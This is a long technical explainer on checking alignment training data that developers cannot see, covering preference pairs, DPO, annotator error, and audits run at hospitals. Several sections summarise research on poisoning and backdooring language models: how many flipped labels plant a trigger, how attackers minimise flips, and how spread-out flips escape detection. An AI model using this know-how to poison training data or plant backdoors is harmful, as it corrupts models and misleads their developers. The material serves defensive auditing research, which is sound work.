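# Verifying the quality of alignment training data that the developer cannot see

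## Who holds the data, and what can be wrong with it

In alignment training, a developer takes a language model that has learned to predict the next word from a very large body of text and teaches it how to behave. The training data comes largely from people, who write or approve answers for the model to imitate, or compare two answers and mark the better one. For everyday questions, a developer can hire people to do this and read everything they produce. In medicine or intelligence work, the people with the relevant expertise already have employers, and their judgments are recorded by hospitals, companies and public bodies that often aren't allowed to share the records. A developer who trains on these records without seeing them needs an indirect way to check their quality.

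### How the data trains a model

A demonstration is a prompt with a response that a person wrote or approved. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model until it gives such responses a high probability. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label marking the one a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that this might have changed. The annotator, the person who supplies the label, preferred the second answer. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and there may be no single correct answer for qualities such as tone or harmlessness.

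In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the developer uses the pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a score r. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula. It makes the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

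Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The developer fits the scores that make the observed labels most probable, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from its starting version. Without the penalty, the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A label flip, which is a label that names the worse response, can affect the scores more than a correct label does, because each label shifts the scores in proportion to how improbable the formula made it. Where the reward model has rightly learned a gap of 2, a correct label pushes the scores with a strength of 0.12, while a flipped label pushes them the other way with a strength of 0.88, about seven times as hard.

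Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. For the penalised objective just described, mathematicians can write down the ideal model: it takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales. Solving for r gives τ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the common term cancels. What remains is a loss that the developer can minimise directly for each pair:

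−log σ( τ · [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and A is the response labeled "preferred". Training raises the probability of A relative to that of B, compared with the starting model. If someone has flipped the label, A is the worse response, and training directly teaches the model to favor it over B. RLHF, by contrast, produces a reward model that an auditor could test separately.

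In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of data to train two small open models to route patients' messages to a physician or a medical assistant. The preferred response was the routing a physician had chosen, and the rejected response was the other one. Training on demonstrations alone raised the score of Meta's Llama 3 on this task only from 0.55 to 0.58, out of a maximum of 1. Adding DPO raised it to 0.74. Flipping the label on a message that needed a physician would teach the model to send that message to an assistant.

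### Why the developer cannot read it

The messages in that experiment came from Stanford's outpatient clinics. The researchers removed the patients' identities but still kept the messages in a cloud account that complies with HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. They published the data for every other task in the study, but not the messages or the models trained on them. Outsiders can judge the labels only from the study's description: one physician graded 2,400 messages, and the researchers dropped 600 of them as ambiguous or not needing a reply. The discharge-note models in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* also run inside hospital infrastructure, and privacy rules prevent publication of the complete patient records behind them.

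European law is stricter in form, and the General Data Protection Regulation puts health data in a special, more sensitive category. Patient consent is one of several grounds on which the law permits the use of such data, although *Linking health data with trust* (2026), from the European health-data project CVDLINK, presents explicit consent as a requirement. Boutros (2026) also points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that the total number of patients may be large while their records are spread across many health systems that cannot easily pool them. A developer of a medical model will therefore often deal with many small data holders, each of which keeps records in its own way.

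Trade secrecy can also keep developers from seeing data. The company Abridge sells software that drafts a clinical note from the conversation between doctor and patient, and doctors correct the drafts. Each correction yields a demonstration (the final note) and something close to a preference pair (the final note and the draft). In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), several of them at Abridge, studied 30,000 such encounters from more than 50 specialties. The corpus is proprietary, so Abridge can read it but other developers cannot. For experiments that others could repeat, the researchers built a partly synthetic substitute from older, openly available hospital records.

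When data is classified, the model may have to be trained where the data is held. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that the US Department of War planned to bring copies of companies' models into accredited data centres and train them there on classified material. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. The plan concerns surveillance reports and battlefield assessments rather than preference pairs, but the developer would still usually be unable to see the data used to train its model.

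### Five faults, and one that fits none of them

Random mislabeling is the most ordinary fault. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute it to boredom, fading attention and time pressure, which payment per example makes worse. Statisticians often model it by multiplying the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a reliability factor β for each annotator. An annotator with a high β nearly always picks the better response, and one with a β of zero picks at random. β can also be negative, which describes an annotator who picks the worse response more often than not. Liu and colleagues object that a single number per person is too crude, because the same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and poor on others. The objection is even stronger for a saboteur, who can label all but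 a few prompts correctly.

Systematic bias is harder to deal with because more labels do not average it away. For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians relabel each of 7,034 medical preference pairs from public datasets labeled by ordinary users. The physicians matched the users' choices only 60 to 64% of the time. The users were not necessarily careless and may have valued different things in an answer. In *When AI Colludes*, Tahseen (2026) suspects a related bias in mental health, where annotators tend to reward responses that agree with the user and nobody checks whether the user's account of events was reliable. Tahseen argues this as a clinician and provides no measurements.

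A dataset can also have correct labels on the wrong cases. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) uses patient messages from a single hospital system and patient portal, and warns that its results may not carry over to places with other patients and other ways of working. Inspecting the labels will not uncover this fault, because finding it requires comparing the dataset with something outside it.

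Fabricated records are prompts, responses or labels that did not come from the people who supposedly produced them. The mild form requires no malice. Casper and colleagues described in 2023 how workers increasingly pass their tasks to chatbots. The resulting labels may well be more consistent than labels from people, so a check that rewards consistency would favour them.

Deliberately flipping labels is a form of poisoning, which means altering training data to change what the trained model does. For instance, an annotator might mark the harmful response as better whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt and label everything else honestly. A small number of such labels can do damage.

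The doctors' corrections at Abridge have a fault that is not on this list. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes include at least one addition that the model's input does not support, such as a recent laboratory result that the doctor knew about but the input did not include. The addition may be true, and the doctor was right to make it, but a model that learns to write such notes from the input alone learns to make up laboratory results. On the partly synthetic data, training on raw edits brought the model's summaries closer to those of clinicians but also put more unsupported content into them. Filtering out the unsupported edits first, along with those that reflected personal style, kept much of the gain and largely avoided the increase in unsupported content. Someone has to compare the input, the draft and the correction to do that filtering.

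### Disagreement that is not error

Verification is harder because competent people disagree. In the ClinAlign data, the three physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, for a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With that many splits, two of these physicians picked at random would differ on about 30% of pairs, and about 15% of all their labels go against the majority. An auditor who treated the majority as the truth would count all of those labels as mistakes.

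As a working distinction, a label is an error if the person who gave it would withdraw it after a second look with all the facts, whereas honest disagreement would survive that second look. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) comes nearest to measuring the difference. HealthBench is a test of medical AI in which physicians judge whether an answer meets a stated criterion, so the data are grades, not preference pairs. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. The rate was 28.0% when the prompt lacked context or was unclear, 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% when the prompt had neither problem. This is mildly good news, because a data holder can supply missing context but can't settle open medical questions. However, the effect explains only about 3% of the variation, and no physician graded the same case twice, so the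 data can't show how many disagreements a second look would have resolved.

A checker also can't easily set the contested cases aside. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict from the meaning of the text which cases the physicians would disagree on, and did no better than chance. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so the disagreement was not caused by a few bad annotators.

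Sometimes, however, one expert does differ consistently. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of AI advice on cancer treatment, two oncologists reviewed 50 cases. One matched every reference label, and the other matched 34. Nine of the second oncologist's 16 disagreements were on the ten cases labelled "insufficient information", perhaps only because this reviewer followed clinical habit where the other followed the written definitions. The sample is too small to prove much, but from the outside such a pattern would look just like bias or even tampering. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge medical urgency, cites a growing literature against always reducing expert disagreement to one correct label. A checking method that treats every departure from the consensus as a fault will penalize the data holders with the most independent-minded doctors.

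### Who has to trust whom

Up to three parties are involved. The data holder keeps the data and may not disclose it. The developer trains the model and cannot read the data. There may also be an auditor, who checks the data or the checking process on behalf of the developer or a regulator. What an auditor can legally see varies from case to case.

How useful a check is depends on the holder. A careful holder has looked for faults, follows the agreed procedure and reports truthfully. A careless holder also follows the procedure and tells the truth as far as it knows, but its data may contain any of the faults above, including flips by an employee with a grudge. A malicious holder may alter the data, run the check on a cleaner set than the one it supplies for training, or invent the result. If a developer simply asks hospitals to run a test and send back the score, it can learn about the data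 of careless hospitals but has no protection against malicious ones.

The holder will usually assume that the developer and the auditor are honest but curious, meaning that they follow the procedure but try to learn what they can from whatever they see. Even a count can reveal private information. If a hospital reports 412 suspicious pairs on Monday and 413 on Tuesday, and only one patient's record joined the set in between, anyone who knows this and sees both counts learns something about that record.

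Differential privacy is the standard defence. The holder adds random noise to what it reports, so that any given report is almost as likely with a particular record in the data as without it. One record can change the probability of any report by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number that sets the strength of the guarantee. If an observer starts with even odds on whether a certain record is in the data, a report can raise their confidence to at most 52% when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1, and just over 99% when it is 5. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. ε is also called a privacy budget, because each further report about the same records uses up more of it. The guarantee is for single records and weakens quickly for groups, so a large batch of bad labels can still be detectable despite noise that hides each individual label.

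### An invented example: twenty hospitals

The following example is invented, and its numbers are only for comparing methods. Twenty hospitals each hold 10,000 preference pairs, 200,000 in all. At one hospital, someone has flipped 800 labels, which is 8% of that hospital's pairs and 0.4% of the pool. All the other labels are correct, meaning that the physicians who gave them would stand by them.

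A checking model reads a pair of responses, decides which is better and compares its verdict with the label. It disagrees with 25% of correct labels and 75% of flipped ones. The first figure is slightly lower than the rate at which two of the ClinAlign physicians disagreed with each other. The second follows from the first if the flipped pairs were chosen at random, because with only two responses to choose from, a checker that rejects a quarter of correct labels will accept that same quarter when they are flipped. Someone more careful would flip the pairs that the checker tends to get wrong, and it would then catch fewer of them.

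| | Pairs | Checker disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Affected hospital, correct labels | 9,200 | 2,300 |
| Affected hospital, flipped labels | 800 | 600 |
| Affected hospital, total | 10,000 | 2,900 |
| Each of the other nineteen | 10,000 | 2,500 |

These are expected counts, and real counts would vary around them. The affected hospital has a disagreement rate of 29%, compared with 25% at the others. A reviewer allowed to read all 2,900 of its suspicious pairs would see 600 flipped labels and 2,300 honest ones, but would not see the other 200 flipped labels.

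## How much bad data it takes to change a model

No audit finds every bad label, so the designer of an audit has to decide how much bad data it must be able to catch. In the invented example, 800 flipped labels among 200,000 could be harmless or more than enough to plant a hidden behaviour. The effect depends partly on whether the flips form a pattern that a model can learn. It also depends on whether the share of bad examples matters or their absolute number, which researchers disagree about.

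### Random flips

Suppose a share f of all labels flips at random. If people would prefer response A with probability p, the labels favour A with probability f + (1 − 2f)p. If the true score gap between two responses is 2, p is 88%. With 20% of labels flipped, the labels favour A 73% of the time and the fitted gap falls to about 1. With 40% flipped, it falls to 0.3. The better response still gets the higher score as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. At 0.4%, the rate in the invented example, the gap shrinks only from 2 to 1.97.

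Experiments on public preference data fit this fairly well. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares models trained with DPO to models that had only supervised fine-tuning. In one setting, the DPO model won 85.4% of comparisons when trained on the original labels, 80.4% when a fifth of the labels were flipped, and 69.8% when two fifths were flipped. In another, the figures were 72.2%, 64.6% and 56.1%. The win rate falls much less with some variants of DPO.

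Label flips that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones, even when nobody intends harm. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a small model trained with DPO on Anthropic's public preference data picked the response people preferred 63.3% of the time. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels lowered this to 62.3%, and flipping 40% lowered it to 57.0%. When the flips depended on response length, flipping 10% lowered it to 51.7%, barely better than guessing. Results at higher rates vary between 52% and 54%, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the difference from random flips is large. Hospital staff who skim long answers could produce errors of this kind.

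### Poisoned preference pairs

Most research on deliberate poisoning concerns backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain feature, the trigger, so ordinary tests miss it. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who marks the more harmful response as better whenever the trigger is present. They used models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and about 42,500 of Anthropic's harmlessness preference pairs.

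The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the smaller version scored the safer response higher in 73% of test pairs. Poisoning 212 pairs, 0.5% of the data, lowered that to 42.5% when the trigger was present. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy stayed at about 74% even when 10% of the data was poisoned.

Changing the language model took more bad data. The backdoor survived the full RLHF pipeline only when about 5% of the pairs, or about 2,100, were poisoned, probably because the annotator can't choose or label what the language model writes during reinforcement learning. A backdoor limited to one harmful topic worked at 3%. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages and never checks the labels. The 5% figure comes from one pipeline and shouldn't be read as a safe limit.

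In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a given company, group or cause favourably or unfavourably, without using a trigger. They added 3,500 pairs to a set of 349,000 (1%) or 2,000 to a set of 44,000 (4.6%). They counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions became more common over three rounds of training and reached at least 10% of answers. By that standard, 18 of 24 attempts worked, and again the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs didn't change.

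The 1% figure understates the poisoning a little, because the responses the attacker wanted also went into the demonstrations, where they made up 5.1% of the larger set. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned language model's answers, it seldom picked the ones the attacker wanted until they had become the majority. They suggest taking demonstrations and preference pairs from different sources. A developer working with twenty hospitals could do this without seeing any of the data.

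### A nearly constant number

The strongest evidence that the share of poisoned data is the wrong measure comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and tried to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

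Their fine-tuning runs are closer to alignment. They trained Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on sets of demonstrations ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. To make GPT-3.5 switch to German after a trigger in more than 80% of cases took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the set. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results, with k poisoned examples in a set of n:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

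By this formula, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, made a much bigger difference. Across the rates tested, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90.

Other papers have found similar thresholds in supervised fine-tuning. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 bad examples in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000, for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested bad examples meant to make a model reveal its training data, and found that 100 of them worked about as well among 10,000 examples as among 2,500. None of these experiments used preference pairs.

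Later training can weaken a backdoor. About 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, but they targeted exactly the unwanted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor couldn't do that. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a backdoor that survived later training, though in a single training run. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 tries on 22.5% of tests after supervised fine-tuning, 24.2% after DPO and 20.0% after a further round of reinforcement learning.

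### The fewest flips that could work

An annotator who can only flip labels has less freedom than one who can add pairs. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyzed label flipping in a simplified form of DPO, where a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. In this model, each flip changes the training gradient by a fixed amount in a fixed direction throughout training. For training to settle on a chosen target model, the flips must cancel the gradient that the honest labels produce at that target. If that gradient has size G, landing exactly on the target takes at least G/(2τ) flips, because each flip changes the gradient by at most 2τ, where τ is the penalty strength in DPO.

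A sharper result takes direction into account. Let B be the strength of the strongest push, and let μ measure how closely the two most similar pushes line up, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (parallel). No attack with K flips can reach the target exactly if

G² > B² · (K + μK(K − 1))

If G is 20 times B, this guarantees that an attacker needs at least 400 flips when μ is 0, but only 20 when μ is 1. Varied data is therefore easier to certify than repetitive data. But μ depends on the two most similar pairs in the set, and any large hospital dataset will contain near-duplicates, so the guarantee may be close to 20 flips. Yang and colleagues also give a certificate based on the combined strength of all the pushes.

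Passing either test rules out every attack with K flips on that target, but a failure is inconclusive. Both tests require naming the target first and computing the push for every pair, and only the data holder can compute the pushes directly. The experiments on real preferences were tiny, with 7 flips among 50 pairs and 10 among 401. The guarantees don't carry over to ordinary language models as they stand, because the pushes change during training.

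Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) examined how many label flips could be removed from an existing attack without changing its effect, in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. A reward model represents each response with a few thousand features. When there are many more pairs than features, many different sets of flips produce the same reward model, and an attacker can choose the smallest. Starting from an attack that flipped 5% of labels to make answers longer, they removed 8 to 13% of the flips on a set of about 74,000 pairs and 20 to 30% on one of about 161,000, but could not remove any on a set of 3,820.

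Even the largest of these reductions leaves about 3.5% of labels flipped, or 5,600 pairs, and the attack with fewer flips sometimes had a weaker effect. The theory also assumes perfect training and an attacker who can adjust the probability of each label. Still, the invented pool of 200,000 pairs is large enough for such reductions, so an auditor shouldn't treat 5% as the minimum, even for attacks without a trigger.

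### Share or number

Several results suggest that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, derived bounds for both RLHF and DPO in which the number of pairs an attacker must add grows with the size of the existing dataset. Yang and colleagues describe this growth as linear. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage and found that the loss of quality on clean text follows a power law in the poisoned share. Rando and Tramèr also concluded that the share matters more, because two passes of reinforcement learning with 3% poisoned prompts produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%. The two passes included more poisoned prompts in total (about 2,550 against 2,130), but many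 were repeats, so the comparison isn't decisive.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because clean data contradicts the bad data in some cases and not in others. If flipped labels teach a model that longer answers are better, every correct label on a similar pair teaches the opposite, and a larger dataset contains more of these correct labels. If all the bad examples share a rare trigger, ordinary examples don't contain it, so they can't correct what the model learns about it. If so, broad changes in behaviour should depend on the share of bad examples in the dataset, and backdoors on the number of bad examples.

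Rando and Tramèr had to poison 5% of their training pairs, or about 2,100, to install a backdoor, which is more than the counts from fine-tuning would suggest. Corrupting the reward model took only 212 pairs, in line with those counts, but the backdoor needed the rest to survive reinforcement learning. They always used the same dataset, so the share and the number of bad pairs rose together, and their results don't show whether 2,100 would still be enough in a pool of 200,000. DPO skips reinforcement learning, so it may well be easier to poison.

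Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of it instructed to answer in German. Every prompt contained the name Michael, and no list contained any German. The resulting model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists, whose prompts contained other names or no name, the model answered prompts containing Michael in German 72% of the time and all other prompts in English. Their explanation is that without the clean lists, the training data doesn't show whether the odd behaviour belongs to the task or to the name. The effect still required about 500 poisoned lists in this experiment.

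The effect has been shown for demonstrations but not for preference pairs. If it carries over, a developer could train a test model on one hospital's data, find nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor after training on the pooled data from all twenty hospitals. The trigger could be as ordinary as that hospital's letter template. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such signs of the data's source before pooling, but haven't tested whether this works.

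### Detection targets for the twenty hospitals

The table converts these results to the invented pool of 200,000 pairs. The last column uses the checking model from the example, where each flip adds half a disagreement on average.

| What the audit should catch | Bad pairs | Share of the pool | Extra disagreements if all are at one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor through full RLHF, by share | 10,000 | 5% | 5,000 |
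| Backdoor in the reward model, by share | 1,000 | 0.5% | 500 |
| The invented flips | 800 | 0.4% | 400 |
| Backdoor from pretraining, by number | 250 | 0.125% | 125 |
| Backdoor from fine-tuning, by number | 50 | 0.025% | 25 |

The 800 flips are far too few to matter if what counts is the share of bad data that full RLHF required, but they are more than three times the number of bad examples that the pretraining backdoor took. Until someone tests whether share or number matters by keeping the number of bad preference pairs fixed and enlarging the clean set, a cautious auditor would aim to catch a few hundred coordinated flips and could tolerate several times as many random errors.

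The gap between the two targets is large in practice. An honest hospital in the example has 2,500 disagreements on average, with a standard deviation of about 43 from chance alone. An extra 5,000 disagreements would be obvious. An extra 125 is nearly three standard deviations, which would be noticeable if hospitals were otherwise identical, but a slightly different mix of patients could easily produce the same difference. Fifty flips would be indistinguishable from chance, as would 250 flips spread evenly over all twenty hospitals, which would add about six disagreements at each. Spreading 10,000 flips evenly would raise every hospital's disagreement rate from 25% to 27.5%, so none would stand out.

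Reading a random sample has the same problem. If 5% of the pool is bad, a reviewer who reads 59 pairs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip. If only 250 pairs are bad, the reviewer must read about 2,400 to have the same chance. The reviewer must also recognise the flip when they see it. If physicians disagreed as often as they did in the ClinAlign data, those 2,400 pairs would also include about 360 honest labels that went against the majority.

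## Checks run where the data is held

A developer who can't read a hospital's preference pairs can send the hospital a program that reads all of them and returns only summaries. Medical research networks already work this way. *Privacy-preserving data quality assessment for federated health data networks* (Tomášik, Kussel et al., 2026) describes one widely used tool, the OHDSI Data Quality Dashboard, which each data holder runs on its own records. It applies more than 3,000 predefined checks for missing, malformed or implausible entries. The hospital has to vet any such program first, because code that can read every record can also hide records in its output.

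Checks of this kind find impossible dates and empty fields, but they can't show whether a physician marked the better of two answers. That requires either testing the labelers or getting a second opinion on their labels.

### Testing the people who label

Hidden test items are pairs with a known answer that someone mixes into an annotator's ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that the right answer should be nearly certain and that the item should look like any other. They used a reward model to select the pairs for which its confidence was highest. On most of six public datasets, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the top tenth of pairs by confidence. In an experiment with 90 paid annotators, these items separated accurate from inaccurate annotators better than items containing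 an instruction such as "Please select the first option", which are easy to spot.

Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of items, up to about a hundred. Adding items helps less when annotators earn a bonus for passing, because they may work just hard enough to pass. They then stay close to the pass mark, and with n items the uncertainty about who passes shrinks only as 1/√(n log n), rather than exponentially in n as it would if their diligence were fixed.

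An annotator who flips 8% of labels at random has a 98% chance of getting at least one of 50 test items wrong. One who flips labels only when a certain phrase appears will get all 50 right unless the phrase is in one of them. Test items also have to be added during labeling, so they can't be used to check records that a hospital already holds.

If several people labeled the same pairs, the program can instead report how often each annotator differs from the others or contradicts their own earlier answers. Filtering on these figures automatically is risky. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistency skews ratings in a particular direction. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. A hospital that filtered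 its data this way before handing it over would change what the model learns about harm, and the developer might never know.

### A second opinion on each label

Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data in *Clean First, Align Later*, which introduces a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Three of the approaches judge the labels directly:

- A language model scores both responses, and the label counts as wrong if the rejected response scores higher. Yeh and Li used OpenAI's GPT-4o. A hospital that may not send its records out would need a model it can run itself.
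- The reward gap is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one, averaged over eight reward models trained on the dataset under test. The pairs with the smallest gaps, between 10 and 40% of the data, count as wrong.
- Six publicly available reward models vote on each pair. The label counts as wrong if most of them score the rejected response higher, or, in a stricter version, if all six do.

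The reward gap is vulnerable to poisoning because its reward models learn from the poisoned labels. A reward gap from a model like the one Rando and Tramèr corrupted would often confirm the flipped labels. Outside models avoid this problem, but they may score responses differently than a hospital's physicians would.

Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and used a separate reward model to score its answers. Higher numbers are better, and only numbers in the same column are comparable.

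| Treatment of disputed pairs | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Single judge, removed | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| Single judge, relabeled | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap, removed | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap, relabeled | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Majority vote, removed | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
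| Majority vote, relabeled | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of reward models disputed gave the highest score on all four datasets. These scores may slightly overstate the benefit of voting, since reward models both cast the votes and graded the result. But GPT-4o, comparing answers independently, also rated the model trained on the vote-cleaned data as at least as good in 65 to 77% of cases. The advantage held for most other base models and training algorithms, though with one algorithm the score on HelpSteer2 fell from 6.920 to 4.305.

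Cleaning can also do harm. Letting a single judge decide what to remove lowered the score on HelpSteer2 from 6.509 to 5.657. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six models disputed cut the score to 3.273, about half the score with uncleaned data. Yeh and Li don't explain this result, which is hard to reconcile with the success of majority voting on the same data.

Removing disputed pairs beat relabeling them in 16 of the 20 comparisons that the benchmark allows. One reason is that pairs are often disputed for reasons other than a flipped label. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority disputed and found many prompts that were only a greeting, or that asked for product descriptions without naming a product. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be poor. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the preferred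 responses unsafe in about 43,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, because the annotators had marked the safer of two answers and often neither was safe.

Yet an automated check finds few label errors in PKU-SafeRLHF. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, on five public preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, the lowest share, compared with 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of Anthropic's data and 47.8% of SHP. A low rate therefore doesn't mean that the pairs are fit for training, and a developer can't set one pass mark for every data holder.

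### How many flips the checks find

PrefCleanBench measures whether cleaning the data improves the trained model. An auditor needs to know what share of the wrong labels each cleaning method finds and how many good labels it flags. Yeh and Li point out that they can't report either figure because they don't know which labels are truly wrong.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured them by flipping labels themselves, in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. An influence function estimates how the loss on a small trusted set of pairs would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

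influence of pair i = −∇L(trusted)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(i)

Here ∇ℓ(i) is the gradient of the loss on pair i, ∇L(trusted) is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set, and H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. A positive value means the pair makes the reward model worse on the trusted set. Computing H exactly is infeasible for a language model, so Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed the gradients. For 100,000 pairs, the compression took about 11 hours and the rest of the calculation took about a minute and a half.

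One test of influence functions used 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, with 6.6% of the labels flipped to favour longer answers or 4.2% flipped to favour flattering ones. The usual measure of such a detector is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random flipped pair as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery. Other scoring methods reached about 0.6, and GPT-4o caught fewer flips at the same rate of false alarms. The checking model in the twenty-hospital example, which flags 75% of flipped labels and 25% of correct ones, would score 0.75.

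Min and colleagues also had people review the 100 most suspicious pairs in the unaltered data. The reviewers judged 47 mislabeled, 38 correctly labeled and 15 ties. They judged 13 of 100 random pairs mislabeled. The pairs that even a good detector ranks as most suspicious therefore include many correct labels.

This method suits hidden data because the developer can write the trusted set and send it with the program. As few as 50 pairs were enough. But the pairs must resemble the hospital's data, which the developer hasn't seen. When Min and colleagues took the trusted set from a different public dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62. They also built each trusted set to expose a bias they already knew about, whereas a developer looking for a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. Medical evidence is thinner and comes from images. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, 2026) found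 nearly 90% of the flipped labels among handwritten digits, but for chest X-rays it reported only that flipped labels had higher influence scores.

### Scoring demonstrations

A demonstration has no rejected response to compare with. Du, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FedDQC*, instead measure how much the instruction helps the model to predict the response:

score = log P(response given the instruction) − log P(response alone)

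If the instruction makes the response twenty times as probable, the score is about 3. If the two are unrelated, it is close to 0. Du and colleagues use the score in federated learning, where each data holder trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends out only the changes to the model. Each holder scores its demonstrations with the shared model and drops those below a common threshold. Training starts with the highest-scoring group, and the holders rescore the remaining demonstrations with the improved model before each later stage.

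To test this, Du and colleagues replaced half of the data in four specialised datasets with low-quality examples. On PubMedQA, which contains questions about medical research, accuracy was 75.0% with clean data, 68.1% with the mixture and 75.1% with FedDQC. On a set of maths problems, it was 29.9%, 20.5% and 29.0%. Training on the best-scoring 70% of a set of real chatbot conversations raised the result on a standard conversation test from 4.475 to 4.780. Scoring the data took about 1% as long as training. Part of the gain came from the order of the training data, since the same filter with randomly ordered data reached only 72.5% on PubMedQA.

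Du and colleagues' examples of low-quality data include garbled or truncated text and answers swapped between questions. These faults all weaken the link between instruction and response, which the score measures. A fluent, relevant answer that recommends the wrong dose would probably score well, as would a poisoned answer written with any care. The score is therefore best at finding clerical damage, and a hospital could report the result as the share of its demonstrations that score below the threshold.

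### Private quality reports

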